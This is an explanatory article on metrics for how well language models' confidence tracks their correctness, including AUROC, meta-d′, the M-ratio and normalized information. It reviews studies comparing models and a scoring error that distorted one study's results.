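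Many comparisons of language models use multiple-choice questions, so they have the same problem. For example, AUROC on science questions rose from 0.522 for Shen's smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.655 for the largest. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random among four options, their accuracies of 33.7% and 91.8% limited their AUROCs to about 0.67 and 0.99. The smallest model got 13% of the way from chance (0.5) to its maximum, and the largest got 32%. If the largest had also got only 13% of the way, its AUROC would have been about 0.56. By this rough estimate, less frequent guessing explains about 0.04 of the 0.13 rise, and more informative confidence explains the rest. Real models often have partial knowledge, though, so the true split could be quite different.

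### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Easier tasks make it easier to judge one's own answers, even when there is no pure guessing. *Signal detection theory* explains this for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. It assumes that each review produces an internal signal, which tends to be higher for positive reviews, and that the model answers "positive" when the signal is above a cut-off. An ideal observer is more confident when the signal is further from the cut-off. If positive and negative reviews produce very different signals, mistakes are rare and mostly close to the cut-off, so the observer has low confidence in them.

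The measure of how different the signals are is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of positive reviews called positive) − z(share of negative reviews called positive)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model labels 84% of the positive reviews and 16% of the negative reviews as positive, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′, their difference, is about 2.

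*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means that the model's confidence ratings reflect only some of the information behind its answers. An M-ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it. Dividing by d′ is meant to remove the advantage a model gets from being good at the task.

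*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied both measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but fell short of the ideal. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed d′ (correlation 0.9). For example, GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks, while its M-ratio stayed about the same. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower AUROC, in line with its lower d′.

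When the models did the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly ranked them in the same order. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the differences were too small or uncertain to matter much in practice. A model can therefore be far better at a task without its confidence reflecting much more of the available information.

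### What human studies show about these measures

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on existing datasets from people doing two-choice tasks. Three of the datasets, with 970 participants in total, included both easier and harder questions. A measure unaffected by performance should give about the same result on both.

| Measure | Average change from hardest to easiest questions, in standard deviations |
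|---|---|
| AUROC | +2.29 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 |

AUROC and meta-d′ were much higher on easier questions. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected for this, and dividing meta-d′ by d′ (the M-ratio) overcorrected slightly. Guggenmos found a similar pattern in a database of 6,912 participants, where the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each increase of 1 in d′.

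If these measures behave the same way with language models, AUROC will favour the more accurate model, and the M-ratio will slightly favour the less accurate one. So if a larger model scored higher on both measures, it would be hard to attribute its advantage to accuracy. But this check works only for two-choice tasks.

### Why the M-ratio doesn't suit open-ended questions

Answering a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't involve telling two categories apart, so d′ has no clear meaning. In an earlier version of the study, Cacioli treated "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and used groups of answers with similar confidence as the ratings. Because d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, their ratio, the M-ratio, was bound to be close to 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among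 right answers or among wrong ones. Cacioli has since dropped the M-ratio for such questions.

Dividing by d′ can also make the results unstable. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave one Llama 3 model the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with its parameters stored as 16-bit numbers and once in a compressed format. The M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.540/0.891 = 0.61 in the compressed format, the lowest of the four subjects tested, and 0.862/0.559 = 1.54 in the 16-bit format, the highest. The four subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC both times.

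Cacioli attributes the change to dividing by d′, which magnifies any shift when d′ is small. That can't be the whole explanation, because meta-d′ itself rose by 60%. The questions were also open-ended, and neither d′ nor meta-d′ is well defined for such questions.

### Normalized metacognitive information

To replace the M-ratio, Cacioli uses a measure based on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once we know the model's confidence:

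normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before we know the confidence. For a model with accuracy a, it is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits. I(correct; confidence) is how much that uncertainty falls, on average, when we learn the confidence.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. It gives half its answers with high confidence, and 95% of those are right. It gives the other half with low confidence, and 65% of those are right.

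- Before we know the confidence, the uncertainty is H(0.80) = 0.722 bits.
- Afterwards, it is H(0.95) = 0.286 bits for the high-confidence answers and H(0.65) = 0.934 for the others, or 0.610 on average.
- The normalized information is (0.722 − 0.610)/0.722 = 0.155.

The measure is 0 if confidence gives no information about which answers are right and 1 if it identifies them exactly. It requires no assumption about internal signals and works for any number of possible answers. With limited data, chance patterns look like information, so Cacioli repeatedly shuffles the confidences among the answers and subtracts the average amount of information found in the shuffled data.

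This measure isn't independent of accuracy either. Of the two students who knew exactly what they knew, the weaker would score 0.33 and the stronger 0.63, again because of lucky guesses. Even without guessing, dividing by H(correct) doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If the model in the worked example were right only 50% of the time, with its confidence on right and wrong answers unchanged, its normalized information would rise from 0.155 to 0.183, while its AUROC would stay at 0.73.

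### Four models of similar size

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses rare. Each model answered each question at seven *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly it chooses tokens, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives results at a temperature of 1.

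| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalized information, TriviaQA | Normalized information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the most informative model had twice the normalized information of the least informative one. The rank correlation between normalized information and accuracy was −0.80, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). This suggests that more accurate models have less informative confidence, but four models are too few to establish that. Eight of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so chance alone would produce one a third of the time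 (p ≈ 0.33). On Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.

Cacioli describes Gemma 2 as the least informative model on both question sets, but Mistral is lowest on Natural Questions in the published figures. The two Llama models also ranked in opposite orders on the two sets. They are the same size, so instruction tuning seems to have had a different effect on each set.

Raising the temperature tests whether normalized information changes when the same model becomes less accurate on the same questions. Accuracy fell in all four models. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, normalized information changed little in the three tuned models, varying by at most 0.027 in each. It changed by 0.103 in the base model, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

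The differences in informativeness also affect which model is more accurate when both can decline questions. Gemma answers 62.7% of all the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 58.4% for the tuned Llama model. If each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, Llama's accuracy would rise to 82.8% and Gemma's to 80.1%.

### How a scoring error produced a stronger result

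The first two versions of Cacioli's study used a less reliable scorer, which accepted an answer only if it matched, or nearly matched, one on a list of correct answers. It therefore often rejected a full sentence that contained the right answer. When Cacioli checked the scores against 1,200 human judgments, the scorer had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write longer replies.

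The third version also accepts longer replies that contain a listed answer. Mistral's measured accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its normalized information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. The second version had reported a rank correlation of −1.00 between informativeness and accuracy, but its p-value was 0.08, the lowest possible with four models.

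Mistral's AUROC was higher with the old scorer (0.855) than with the new one (0.792). If the old scorer had missed correct answers at random, it would have lowered the AUROC, because some of Mistral's confident right answers would have counted as wrong. It must have missed correct answers more often when Mistral's confidence was low, perhaps because it tended to miss them in longer replies, which had lower average token probabilities. Some of the mistakes that Mistral's confidence appeared to predict were therefore the scorer's.

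This problem affects every method of controlling for accuracy, because they all use the same right-or-wrong labels. A scoring error changes the measured accuracy that researchers are trying to equalize and moves answers between the groups whose confidence they compare. If larger models write longer or shorter replies than smaller ones, scoring errors could create or hide an effect of model size.

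The corrected scorer still rejects some correct answers. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and the rate for some models was 2.4 times that for others. At the average rate, a model that scored 50% would be right about 59% of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid these scoring errors but bring back lucky guesses.

### Different sizes within one family

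Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review research on this subject and report that larger models generally do better on such measures. They caution that the evidence is thin and comes mostly from models below 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of unknown size. They also describe a study of reasoning models in which the smallest members of some families had the most informative confidence, though it tested only tasks that involved manipulating digits. (Their review relies on an earlier version of Cacioli's study for its claim that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders. In the third version, AUROC and normalized information rank the four models identically.)

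A direct comparison within one family comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models open-ended trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it knew the answer, yes or no. Their measure resembles d′, but it compares how often the model said "yes" for questions it got right and for questions it got wrong:

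type-2 d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

For example, the 7B model answered "yes" for 48% of the questions it got right and 24% of those it got wrong, which gives −0.05 − (−0.70), or about 0.64.

Park and colleagues then trained the models to judge their own knowledge better. They repeatedly made many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy on its answers and self-assessments, and adjusted the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

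| Model | Accuracy before | Type-2 d′ before | Accuracy after | Type-2 d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.20 | 41.9% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 0.29 | 51.2% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 0.64 | 60.7% | 0.94 |

Before this training, informativeness rose with size. Higher accuracy can't explain the small rise from 1.5B to 3B, because the 3B model was less accurate. But the 3B model did comparatively badly when the researchers used the probability of "yes" instead of the yes-or-no answer, with an AUROC of only 0.601, so the evidence for a steady improvement across the three sizes is weak. The 7B model was clearly the most informative on type-2 d′, but it was also the most accurate.

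After the training, size made almost no difference to AUROC, which was about 0.75 for all three models even though their accuracies differed by up to 19 percentage points. The 1.5B model's type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one point, so neither size nor accuracy can account for that improvement. The smallest model must have been able to judge its own knowledge much better than it did before the training.

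This improvement also carried over to new facts. Park and colleagues taught the original 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia only. On questions about the fictional events, its type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

### Informative confidence can still be badly calibrated

None of these measures can show on its own whether larger models are better calibrated. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. This person has a perfect AUROC of 1 and normalized information of 1. But if 40% of the answers are wrong, ECE is 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40.

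The commercial models that Park and colleagues tested show a milder version of this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same type-2 d′ (0.94 and 0.95), so their self-assessments were about equally informative. But GPT-5.2 was overconfident, classifying 92.6% of the questions as known and answering 85.2% correctly, while Claude was underconfident, classifying 82.2% as known and answering 93.2% correctly.
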